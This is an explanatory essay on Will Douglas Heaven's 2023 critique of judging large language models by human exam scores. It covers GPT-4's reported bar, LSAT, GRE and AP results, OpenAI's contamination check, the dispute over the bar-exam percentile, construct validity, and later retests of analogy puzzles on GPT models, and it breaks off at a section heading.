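# Will Douglas Heaven's 2023 critique of judging AI by human exam scores

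## The exam scores reported for GPT-4 in spring 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Its predecessor GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI published a long list of exam scores with GPT-4, and the bar result was the most widely repeated. In August, those scores prompted Will Douglas Heaven to argue in MIT Technology Review that high marks on tests made for people are weak evidence of what an LLM can do.

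The full list of scores in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has 34 rows, ranging from university admission tests to sommelier theory exams. OpenAI described GPT-4's performance on most of the academic and professional exams as "human-level", but the scores are very uneven. On the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American graduate schools use for admissions, GPT-4 came close to full marks in the verbal section but scored near the middle of test takers in writing. On the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, university-level tests for school pupils with a top grade of 5, it got a 5 in biology and a 2 in English literature. OpenAI included the weak results in its list, and Semafor's *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* reported the poor writing scores alongside the good results that same week.

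| Exam | GPT-4 (percentile) | GPT-3.5 (percentile) | Questions matched in GPT-4's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298/400 (~90th) | 213/400 (~10th) | 0% |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 (~88th) | 149 (~40th) | 39% |
| GRE Verbal | 169/170 (~99th) | 154/170 (~63rd) | 25% |
| GRE Writing | 4/6 (~54th) | 4/6 (~54th) | 100% |
| AP Biology | 5 (85th–100th) | 4 (62nd–85th) | 1% |
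| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 92% |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30/150 (6th–12th) | 36/150 (10th–19th) | 4% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) | 0% |

### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI used the most recent publicly available official past papers it could find, or practice exams from study books it bought. For multiple-choice papers, the prompt began with questions from a similar exam, each with an explanation and the right answer. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for the new question and picked a letter. For most exams, OpenAI obtained two papers, adjusted its method on one, and ran GPT-4 on the other once for the final score.

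GPT-4 wrote each essay once, after a prompt that included a high-scoring sample essay, and one or two contractors with experience of grading such essays marked it. OpenAI marked the other written answers itself, using the official rubrics. It then combined the section scores into an overall score, using whatever public conversion method it could find, and looked up the percentile. OpenAI said it did not train GPT-4 specifically for these exams.

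The bar exam was the exception because outside collaborators ran it. They were the legal AI company Casetext and CodeX, a centre for legal informatics at Stanford University. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The Uniform Bar Exam takes twelve hours over two days. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents. The researchers bought official multiple-choice questions from earlier sittings and took the written questions from the July 2022 exam. They gave GPT-4 the parts of each written question one at a time because they had noticed that its answers were more detailed that way.

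Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded the written answers against sample "good" answers that state bars publish. GPT-4 got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with an average of 68% for human candidates, and scored 4.2 out of 6 on the essays. Katz and colleagues put the total at 297, one point below OpenAI's figure. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark between 260 and 270.

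### The check for contamination

GPT-4's training data included little or no text from after September 2021, its cut-off date. Any exam paper that was online before then may have been in the data, possibly with its answers. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A high score on a contaminated exam may reflect recall of the answers. OpenAI gave no details of how it had built the training data, so outsiders could not search it for exam questions and had to rely on the company's own check.

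For that check, OpenAI stripped all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training text, leaving only letters and digits. It then took three random 50-character strings from each question, or the whole question if it was shorter. If any of these strings appeared in the training text, the question counted as contaminated. OpenAI recalculated the score without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the original and recalculated scores.

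Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, called this method "superficial and sloppy" in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a March 2023 post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Their main complaint was that it would miss a copy of a question with different names and numbers. Whether it would depends on how the copy differs. Suppose an online copy of a 600-character question differs in one digit near the middle. A random 50-character string, about ten English words without spaces, has about a 9% chance of covering that digit (50 of the 551 possible positions). The chance that all three strings cover it is below one in a thousand, so OpenAI would almost certainly have caught the copy. It would have missed a paraphrase, a translation, or a version with new details in every line. It could also miss a short question, since one change in the middle of a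 90-character question alters every string that OpenAI could have drawn. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested comparing texts by similarity of meaning instead, while conceding that there is no objective answer to how similar is too similar.

Matches can also overstate how much of an exam GPT-4 had seen. OpenAI used the 2022 AP essay questions, which came out after the training data cut-off, yet all three English literature questions matched. A small amount of later text did get into the training data, but the matching strings more likely came from a poem or a page of a novel quoted in the questions, or from instructions repeated every year. The figure of 92% for that exam therefore does not mean that GPT-4 had seen 92% of it.

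The results do not suggest that GPT-4 relied on leaked answers. OpenAI found no matches for the bar exam. On the LSAT it found matches for 39 of 100 multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 did worse on those (64% right) than on the other 61 (84%). Without the matched questions, its LSAT score would have risen from 163 to 169. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, GPT-4 did better on the matched questions (76%) than on the rest (60%), but there were only ten unmatched questions. OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect overall, because the differences were as often positive as negative. That is a fair reading of the check, but the check compares different questions, and the matched ones may have been harder or easier. If the search missed many copies, the unmatched group also contained leaked questions.

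Narayanan and Kapoor trusted the bar exam score more than the others in the table. Casetext and Stanford were involved, and they took this as a sign that the exam was fresh, meaning written after the training cut-off or never published. They were right about the essays and practical tasks, which dated from ten months after the cut-off. But the multiple-choice questions came from earlier sittings and were on sale to anyone preparing for the exam, so the case against contamination in that half of the exam rests on the paywall and the string check.

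### The dispute over the bar exam percentile

The press reported GPT-4's percentile because a score of 298 means little to most people. But the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI named no source for the one it reported. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for a source, and the closest was a footnote in the March 2023 draft by Katz and colleagues, which cited a chart from "a recent exam administration". One chart that fits is from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

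Most candidates graduate in spring and take the bar exam in July, and many February candidates have already failed it. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters score much lower than first-time candidates, so the median on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score of 298 falls to about the 68th percentile when compared with July candidates.

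The July exam also includes repeaters, roughly 23% of candidates nationally, so Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile among first-time candidates alone. No chart exists for that group, so the estimate relied on some assumptions. First-timers have a mean multiple-choice score of 143.8, and the examiners scale the essays to match, which gives a mean total of 287.6. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and calculated its spread from the share of first-timers who reach the pass mark in New York. The percentiles in the paper imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. This puts GPT-4's score 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the mean, at the 62nd percentile.

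The last comparison is with first-timers who passed. About 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 scored higher than 62% of all first-timers, so among the 69% who pass, it scored higher than (62 − 31) / 69, or 45%. Martínez gives its percentile as 45th in the results tables but 48th in the abstract. The same calculation gives 48th for a score of 300, so 45th seems to be correct for GPT-4's score of 298.

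| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | ~68th | ~86th | ~48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | ~62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
| Those who passed (estimate) | ~45th | ~69th | ~15th |

GPT-4 was weakest on the written part, and Martínez doubted even that score. The graders had neither an official rubric nor training in grading bar exams, and at first they knew which answers were GPT-4's. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got 75.6%, which supported the original score. But the wording of the prompt mattered a good deal. On the same questions, GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer and 79.5% when given worked examples and detailed instructions. Those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates.

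Katz and Bommarito rejected the revision and stood by the 90th percentile, as Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reported that May. They called the figure conservative because they had set aside GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which by anecdotal accounts had set law students back. They also said the final version of their paper would correct misunderstandings in the public discussion. Martínez has the better argument on the choice of comparison group. Neither of their reasons addresses the point about repeaters, and Martínez's July chart, which dates from 2018 and so also predates the pandemic, still gives the 68th percentile.

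The dispute does not overturn GPT-4's pass. Its score of 298 is 28 points above the usual passing mark, and Martínez agreed that the essay grades would have to be wildly wrong to change that result. GPT-4 also ranks well above GPT-3.5 in every comparison group. Among first-time test takers, the rank rises from about the 2nd percentile to the 62nd.

### Questions from before and after the cut-off

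Comparing a model's results on questions from before and after its training cut-off is a more direct way to look for contamination than matching strings. Most professional exams do not allow this because their questions carry no clear dates, but programming contests do. The website Codeforces has published problems in dated rounds since 2010, and solutions go online after each contest. Soon after GPT-4's release, the software engineer Horace He tried it on problems from the site's easy category. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

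Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the window by giving GPT-4 easy problems from different points in 2021. It regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September, and the cut-off lies between those dates. When they gave it only a problem's title, it answered with a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, though the round number was off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so the link must have come from memory.

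These were small, informal tests, and recent problems might just have been harder. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues addressed that objection in October 2023 in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They collected problems from 2010 to 2023 from Codeforces, along with problems from the mathematical puzzle site Project Euler, and measured what share of each problem's test cases GPT-4's program passed. They also counted how often each problem was mentioned on the code-sharing site GitHub, as a rough measure of how often its solution appeared online. After controlling for official difficulty ratings, they found that GPT-4 did better on problems with more mentions, but only if the problems dated from before the cut-off. If popular problems were just easier in a way the ratings missed, GPT-4 should also have done better on the popular ones published after the cut-off. This is strong evidence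 that GPT-4 was drawing partly on what it had seen in training when it solved older Codeforces problems.

None of this undermines OpenAI's own Codeforces figure. OpenAI used ten recent contests with about six problems each and gave the model ten attempts per problem. GPT-4 solved nothing in roughly half of the simulated contests, and its average rating was 392, below the 5th percentile of human competitors. The test that controlled most carefully for dates thus produced one of the worst results in the table. This doesn't show that GPT-4's other scores would have collapsed in the same way on new questions, because each Codeforces problem requires a new algorithm, while a bar exam requires applying known rules to new circumstances. The July 2022 essays, which came after the cut-off, still earned a passing grade. By December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model had reached a Codeforces rating of 2727, which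 Codeforces user raoxj discussed within days in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* (2024).

In the same spring, researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on official practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which the examiners sell and do not post online. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on the larger of two question sets, GPT-4 answered 83.8% of the questions correctly with no worked examples in the prompt and 86.7% with five. GPT-3.5 scored 49.1% and 53.6% respectively. The pass mark is about 60%. About one question in seven referred to an image that the model could not see. With five examples, GPT-4 still got 70% of those right, often by working out the most likely answer from the patient's history.

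Nori and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4 reproduce the questions from memory. It regenerated questions from a well-known public reading-comprehension set almost word for word 17% of the time, but never reached 50% overlap on the medical questions. They acknowledge that failing to reproduce a question proves little, although succeeding is good evidence of memorisation. Still, this result and the paywall together make recall of leaked answers an unlikely explanation for a score so far above the pass mark. Contamination was real in spring 2023 and mattered a great deal for older programming problems, but the available evidence does not show that it produced the law and medicine results.

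### What a professional exam measures

Narayanan and Kapoor considered contamination a smaller problem than construct validity, the degree to which a test score is evidence of the ability the test is said to measure. In AI Snake Oil, they credited the linguist Emily Bender with the point that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when given to machines. A bar exam covers a small part of what lawyers do, but it works as a filter for people because someone who can answer its questions has usually picked up other skills that they will use at work. An LLM trained on a huge number of similar questions and explanations may reach the same answers with much shallower reasoning, which may fail when a client brings a new technology or a court has just changed the law.

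On this view, whether an exam was contaminated matters less than it seems. Bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's daily work, so practice on any of them could inflate the estimate of how useful the model would be on the job. Professional exams also emphasize subject knowledge, which is what LLMs are best at. Martínez noted that people take the bar exam closed-book, while GPT-4 in effect takes it open-book. And since candidates gain nothing professionally from beating the pass mark by a wide margin, a high percentile is weaker evidence of a lawyer's ability than it would be in a competitive admissions test.

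One sign of shallow reasoning would be brittleness, a large drop in score after small changes to the questions that would not trouble a person. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an example from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who changed some details of a business-school exam question and found that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got it wrong. A reader commented on their post that GPT-4 had answered Mitchell's version correctly every time in a quick trial. One question is too little evidence to settle the matter, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves asked for a more elaborate experiment.

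The argument from construct validity is strongest against the headline claim that GPT-4 outscored nine out of ten would-be lawyers. It is weaker against comparisons between models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given the same bar exam under much the same conditions, so GPT-4's 85-point lead is evidence of some improvement, even if the exam cannot show how much of it would carry over to legal work. Some of the evidence on this was already unfavourable in 2023. GPT-4's written answers, the part of the exam closest to what lawyers do, ranked far below its multiple-choice answers, and Martínez cites a study from that year in which GPT-4 performed below average on law school exams.

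Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to stop comparing people with AI and instead study professionals who use these tools in their jobs. They recommended starting with close observation because nobody yet knew what to measure. They welcomed the medical study because its questions were behind a paywall and it acknowledged the gap between an exam and a clinic, though it had not tested GPT-4 in a clinic either.

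## What the August 2023 article argued

Will Douglas Heaven is a senior editor at MIT Technology Review, where he covers artificial intelligence. He has a doctorate in computer science and was once chief technology editor of New Scientist. His article of 30 August 2023 was headlined "Large language models aren't people. Let's stop testing them as if they were." and also circulated as "AI hype is built on high test scores. Those tests are flawed." Both titles are blunter than the text. Heaven (2023) wrote that most of the problems come from how people interpret the results, and that researchers disagreed about whether to improve the tests or stop using human ones.

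### The argument step by step

The argument is spread over the whole article. Set out in order, it has five steps:

1. When a person does well on an exam, it is usually safe to conclude that the person has the knowledge or skill in question. That conclusion rests on assumptions about people, for example that someone who can answer one question can also answer a similar one.
2. Nobody has shown that these assumptions hold for an LLM.
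3. LLMs learn from vast amounts of online text, which probably includes past papers and their answers.
4. A small change to a question can turn an LLM's pass into a failure.
5. A high score alone therefore does not show that the model has the skill.

This conclusion concerns the evidence and does not imply that the skill is absent. Heaven asked whether a good score came from understanding, a "mindless statistical trick" or rote repetition, and did not choose among them.

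He also admitted that the first step is only roughly true of people, since exams and IQ tests favour those who are good at taking them. *Line Goes Up?* (2025), a paper on the limits of benchmarks, reports that people who practise for an IQ test get higher scores, but those scores become worse at predicting how they will do on other tasks. Psychologists therefore recommend limits on how often one person takes the same test. Developers can adapt an LLM to a test far more thoroughly than a coach can prepare a person. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a special rule for machines, because psychologists already discount the scores of people who have practised.

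Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute had made much the same case seven weeks before Heaven. Her essay in the journal Science, *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Mitchell, 2023), responded to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks who thought that AI more intelligent than people might be close. Besides contamination and brittleness, Mitchell described shortcut learning, in which a system finds the right answers through a pattern unrelated to the skill being tested. One system for recognising malignant skin tumours relied partly on whether the picture included a ruler, because pictures of harmless tumours seldom did. Another reached human-level scores on a reasoning benchmark by picking up on keywords. For instance, answers containing the word "not" were more likely to be correct.

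A new exam would not expose this kind of shortcut if its writers had the same habits as the writers of earlier ones. Developers often train such systems on examples from the benchmark itself, so the systems can easily learn its quirks. OpenAI said it did not train GPT-4 this way for the exams it took, so the risk of its learning such shortcuts was probably smaller.

Mitchell concluded that two assumptions were "not yet appropriate for AI systems": that a test taker cannot memorise vast amounts of related text, and that one who answers correctly can apply the same understanding elsewhere. Mitchell wanted developers to be more open about training, and endorsed the cognitive scientist Michael Frank's proposal to give a model several versions of every question and to vary the underlying concept systematically.

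### What the researchers disagreed about

Mitchell's main objection in Heaven's article is that although people have given machines IQ tests since the beginning of AI, a machine's result "doesn't mean the same thing that it means for a human". *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, includes an early example, ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles from IQ tests. A programmer who has seen the test can work out a general solution and write it into the program, much as Evans did with ANALOGY, so its score reflected his intelligence more than its own. Nobody writes the answers into an LLM by hand, so the equivalent worry is what it absorbs in training.

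Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argued that psychology tests rely on assumptions that "may not hold for large language models". Lucy Cheke, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, thought it reasonable to test how well a system does a particular task, but not to use the result to make claims about general abilities. Her objection applies equally to tests written for machines.

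Natalie Shapira, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, went further and said that current methods create an "illusion" of greater capabilities than really exist. The five steps do not give that claim enough support, because doubts about a test do not show that the model lacks the capability. Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard University, objected that researchers look at whether a model passes a test but do not know how it passes.

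Some of the disputed results came from Taylor Webb, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had found that GPT-3 beat undergraduates on some analogy problems. He defended the finding by saying that he had written the problems from scratch. But he agreed that it was hard to interpret, and he pointed out that GPT-3 had failed a task that children find easy. He said "we really can't conclude much of anything" about the exams with questions and answers online. That objection doesn't apply to all of GPT-4's exam results, because the bar exam essays were newer than its training data and the medical questions were behind a paywall.

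Most of the researchers Heaven quoted wanted better experiments, and Cheke and Weidinger suggested borrowing methods from studies of animals and infants. Heaven reported that others wanted to abandon human tests altogether. This view gave the article its headline, but nobody in the article defends it in detail. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) defends it using measurement theory. Test designers choose questions and set the scoring by studying the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. There is no guarantee that a score means the same thing outside that population, so an AI model may get a score without having the ability the test measures in people.

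Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers must establish measurement invariance before comparing two groups on a test. This means that members of both groups with the same level of a trait have the same chances of each result. In symbols, F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where X is the test result, ξ is the trait, y is a level of that trait, g is the group and F is the distribution of results. For example, if lawyers with a certain level of skill answer a question correctly 70% of the time, an LLM with the same skill should too. If the LLM has memorised the answer, it will be right every time, and its score will overstate its skill.

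This is a good reason not to treat an LLM's score as a measure of a human trait without checking, but a weaker reason to stop using human tests. If invariance fails, the scores of people and models are not comparable, but the model may still have the ability being tested. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and that nobody can prove LLMs lack personality. Testing only whether a model can answer legal questions also requires less theory than measuring its personality.

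### The eggs and the marshmallow

Heaven illustrated brittleness with a puzzle about stacking objects. In March 2023, researchers at Microsoft published a paper claiming to have found "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in GPT-4, meaning early signs of an ability to handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. In one test, they asked GPT-4 for a stable way to stack nine eggs, a laptop, a book, a nail and a bottle. Its answer, which Heaven called "not bad," included placing the laptop on the eggs, screen down and keyboard up. The laptop would fit within the outline of the book and the eggs, and its flat, rigid surface would support the next layer.

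Mitchell then tried the puzzle with different objects: a glass of water, a marshmallow, a toothpick and a bowl of pudding. GPT-4's answer was to stand the toothpick in the pudding, push the marshmallow onto it and rest the full glass on top, with a warning that the stack was delicate and might not be very stable.

GPT-4 could have given a better answer to Mitchell's puzzle by putting the bowl on top of the glass, the marshmallow on the pudding and the toothpick in the marshmallow. So it made a real mistake about what a marshmallow can support, which refutes any claim that it reasoned reliably about everyday objects. The mistake does not show how often GPT-4 made such errors, because Heaven reported one answer to each puzzle, and Mitchell's may have been harder because it had no flat, solid objects like the book and the laptop. It also does not show that GPT-4 had memorised its answer about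 the eggs, because a model with a patchy grasp of physics would also get some puzzles right and others wrong.

### Whether failures are ambiguous too

A failure, like a pass, can have several explanations, but Ullman, who had tested GPT-3.5 on altered versions of theory-of-mind stories, thought that failures should count for more. Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) gives the example of a machine that answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but completely fails at 213 × 261. Its average is over 99%, yet the failure suggests that it has memorised a table rather than learned a general method of multiplying.

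The example is convincing because a memorised table would produce this pattern. But the failure is evidence only against the claim that the machine has a general method, and the machine may still be useful for small numbers. The example is also weaker if the new question is harder than the old ones, and plenty of people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads.

Some failures come from the layout of the question. In one of Ullman's altered stories, an accidental second space between two sentences raised the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong word from 36% to 53%, which changed its answer. Ullman first reported this as a failure, then corrected it in a later version of the paper. The extra space has nothing to do with what the person in the story believes, so the wrong answer was poor evidence about theory of mind, but it did show how easily a small formatting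 change could alter the model's answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor described this sensitivity to prompts as one of the three hard problems in testing LLMs, along with contamination and construct validity. When other researchers reported that ChatGPT's behaviour had changed over time, Narayanan and Kapoor found that it needed slightly different prompts to show its abilities, and found no evidence that it had lost any.

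Mitchell's work took account of this problem. GPT-4 had done worse than people on ConceptARC, a set of shape-pattern puzzles that Mitchell helped develop, but the researchers had used simple prompts with no worked example. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) repeated the test with more detailed instructions and an example. GPT-4 still did worse than people, so the simple prompts cannot fully explain the earlier result.

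Failures on changed questions are therefore ambiguous, but they can settle some disputes that passes cannot. A model with a robust ability should succeed on every fair version of a question, so repeated failures on fair versions refute the claim that it has one. To show that a model has none of the ability, researchers would have to try many versions and prompts, and test people on the same changes. When results fall between these cases, people can disagree about how to describe them. *A test of artificial intelligence*, a 2023 feature in Nature, quotes a source who doubts whether to call it "knowing" when a system does the right thing 80% of the time and something bizarre the other 20%.

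### The charge of moving the goalposts

Near the end of his article, Heaven took up a familiar complaint about AI sceptics, that whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, they decide the test did not measure intelligence. Mitchell recalled that fifty years earlier people had thought a computer would need human-level intelligence to beat a chess grandmaster. Computers then did it through brute calculation. Mitchell asked whether the sceptics had changed their standard or whether "we were wrong about intelligence".

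Chess supports Mitchell's reply because programmers knew how their machines won, whereas nobody could explain GPT-4's bar exam answers in the same way. Ullman sympathised with the complaint but thought the old dispute was different this time because people didn't know how the model produced its answers.

The complaint has more force against a sceptic whom no test result could persuade. In his theory-of-mind paper, Ullman recommended starting from a strong presumption that LLMs lack the ability, because people readily see minds where there are none. He thought later models might pass both the standard tests and his variations. Even then, he argued, people could trust the tests for children and doubt them for LLMs, since they also judge minds by the processes behind the behaviour. For example, a recorded "have a nice day" does not deserve the same response as a greeting from a person. He also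 worried that a systematic set of new variations would just give developers more training material.

Each of these points is reasonable, but together they mean that no score would count in a model's favour. Ullman told Heaven that a technique for finding out what models have learned could more easily convince him, so he is open to evidence other than scores. Such evidence matters a great deal to someone who wants to know if GPT-4 reasons as people do, but much less to a law firm that wants to know how often the model answers new questions correctly.

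### Errors and omissions

Heaven's most serious slip is treating two models as one when he sums up the puzzle. After describing the children's task that GPT-3 failed, he asked how to make sense of "a machine that passes the bar exam but flunks preschool", but GPT-4 was the model that passed the bar exam. Results from an older model and a newer one cannot show that a single model has such uneven abilities, although GPT-4's marshmallow answer is some evidence of it.

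Heaven also wrote that OpenAI had checked that the exams contained no text from GPT-4's training data. But OpenAI reported that the model had seen a minority of the problems during training, a fact that would have helped his case. He wrote that OpenAI claimed GPT-4 had "aced" the exams, and did not mention the poor results in the same list. Besides the low grades in English, GPT-4 solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers. He also left out the dispute over its bar exam percentile, though Reuters had covered it in May.

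Heaven wrote that GPT-4's training cut-off was before 2021, but it was September 2021. The error matters because, with the earlier cut-off, many of the 2021 Codeforces problems that GPT-4 solved for AI Snake Oil would have been new to the model, and its success would look like reasoning. He also made the smaller mistake of saying that Webb's study appeared in Nature, when it appeared in Nature Human Behaviour.

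### Reception

The article reached readers well outside AI research. The payments news site PYMNTS reposted its opening. On the day of publication, a reader posted a critical *Letter to Editor* (2023) on LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about the dangers of advanced AI. The reader took Heaven's message to be that the technology was over-hyped and less scary than many people claimed, and asked what an LLM would have to do before the magazine started to worry, given that writing code, winning at Go and making art had all once seemed far off.

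In the letter, the reader attributes to Heaven a claim he did not make, that weak tests make AI safe to ignore. A test that cannot establish an ability cannot rule it out either. But the reader asked a good question, and the article has no clear answer beyond Ullman's wish to see inside the models.

Sühr and colleagues later made the case for abandoning human tests in *Position*, a paper that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists for 2026. They do not cite Heaven.

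Heaven returned to the subject in March 2024 with "Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why". The LessWrong reader updated the letter to welcome the article as a helpful account of how little anyone knew about what happens inside LLMs and when new abilities will appear. In July 2024, in another piece for MIT Technology Review, Heaven asked whether it is enough for a computer to seem intelligent when it does things that people would take as signs of intelligence in a person.

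## Retests of the article's psychological examples, 2023 to 2026

Heaven's article discusses two disputes among psychologists, over whether GPT-3 could reason by analogy and whether GPT-3.5 had a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. Researchers have kept changing the tests and repeating them on newer models, and not all the results favour the sceptics.

### GPT-3 and the digit matrices

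In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 four kinds of analogy problem. They invented one of these, the digit matrix, as a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a three-by-three grid of shapes. A simple puzzle has the rows 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank. The numbers rise by one along each row and down each column, so the answer is 6. Harder puzzles combine up to three rules or use a logical rule, such as that one cell in each row must contain every digit from the other two.

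GPT-3 did better on average than 40 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, though the best student made no errors. When both had to produce the answer, the odds ratio was 1.88, so if the students had got 60% right, GPT-3 would have got about 74%. Its lead was larger when it could choose from a list of answers. GPT-3 also tended to make more errors on the same kinds of puzzle as the students did, which Webb and colleagues took as a sign of human-like reasoning.

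The students did better than GPT-3 at picking which of two stories had the same pattern of cause and effect as a third. GPT-3 also failed a problem from a study in which children had to move gumballs into an out-of-reach bowl using objects such as a walking cane and a cardboard tube. Children were more likely to find a particular solution if they first heard a similar story about a genie moving jewels between bottles. Even after the story, GPT-3 mostly proposed elaborate plans that could not have worked. But when asked to compare the story with the problem, it matched all the main parts correctly. Webb and colleagues therefore attributed the failure to its poor grasp of physics, and noted that the children had real objects in front of them.

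Mitchell objected that using digits removes the visual part of Raven's test. A person looking at the shapes must first work out what the objects are and which features matter, whereas the digits are already separated. Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, report that she also doubted that the two tests are equally complex. Webb and colleagues acknowledged the missing visual step, but pointed out that people make about as many errors on the digit version as on the original. That shows the two tests are about equally hard for people, but not that a model that solves one could solve the other. Mitchell's objection therefore holds against any claim that GPT-3 had passed Raven's test, though it does not affect the narrower finding that GPT-3 could work out rules from digits.

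### Changed alphabets and a moved blank

Webb and colleagues had also used letter puzzles. In one, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. GPT-3 outscored 57 undergraduates on these puzzles as well, but puzzles of this type had been on the web for years. Hodel and West, at the University of Washington, therefore made variant tests, which need the same ability but are unlikely to be in the training data. They shuffled the alphabet so that it began x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and made the last letter move two places instead of one. In that alphabet, x y l k becomes x y l b, so t n j r should become t n j a.

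The 121 students who tried these puzzles did about as well as on the originals. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six puzzle types. It held up on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order, where every letter of the answer is already in the puzzle.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested people and three GPT models on letter puzzles with a broader set of changes. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with an invented one made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the changed ones, especially the symbols. GPT-4 almost always gave the right answer when asked which letter came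 next in the new alphabets, so it had not misunderstood them. On the hardest puzzles the gap was small, and people got 26% right and GPT-4 20%.

Lewis and Mitchell changed the digit matrices in two ways, by moving the blank to a random cell and by replacing the digits with symbols:

| | Original puzzles | Blank moved | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
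| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Replacing digits with symbols made little difference, which is evidence that the models were not relying on familiar runs of digits. Lewis and Mitchell left out puzzles with rising or falling numbers from this test, since symbols have no order. Both models scored about 33 percentage points lower when the blank was moved. When the blank comes last, the answer is the next item in the text, which is what an LLM learns to predict. The models may have been good at continuing a pattern but much worse at using it to fill a gap in the middle.

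The order of the answers also affected GPT-4. In the story problems, it chose the correct story 18 times out of 18 when that story came first, but 13 times when it came second. People scored 78% either way. Rewording the correct story lowered GPT-4's score from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%, but with 18 stories, the difference between those drops could be due to chance.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the shuffled alphabets test counting. They argued that a model has to work out positions in a list to find the letter two places after r, and that LLMs are bad at this. They gave Hodel and West's alphabet to GPT-4, along with a tool for running code. GPT-4 often wrote code to look up each letter's position without being told to, and it solved about as many puzzles as people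 did. It did equally well with a newly shuffled alphabet, so it was not recalling published answers. Of its mistakes, 46% followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

Lewis and Mitchell answered that solving these letter puzzles requires knowing only which letter follows which, not that b is the sixth letter. They also thought counting positions went against the puzzles' purpose, which was to study analogy without arithmetic.

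The experiment with code has another weakness. GPT-4 also wrote out its reasoning when it could run code, but was told to give only the answer when it could not, so some of the improvement may have come from writing out the reasoning. GPT-4's results on ten puzzles that continued a sequence with a two-place jump still give the counting explanation some support. It got nine wrong, and on those it had not used code to measure the jump.

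The critics were right that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on altered puzzles when they had to answer at once, while people mostly did not. But GPT-4's success with code and its steady scores with symbols are hard to explain if it had only memorised old puzzles.

### The popcorn bag

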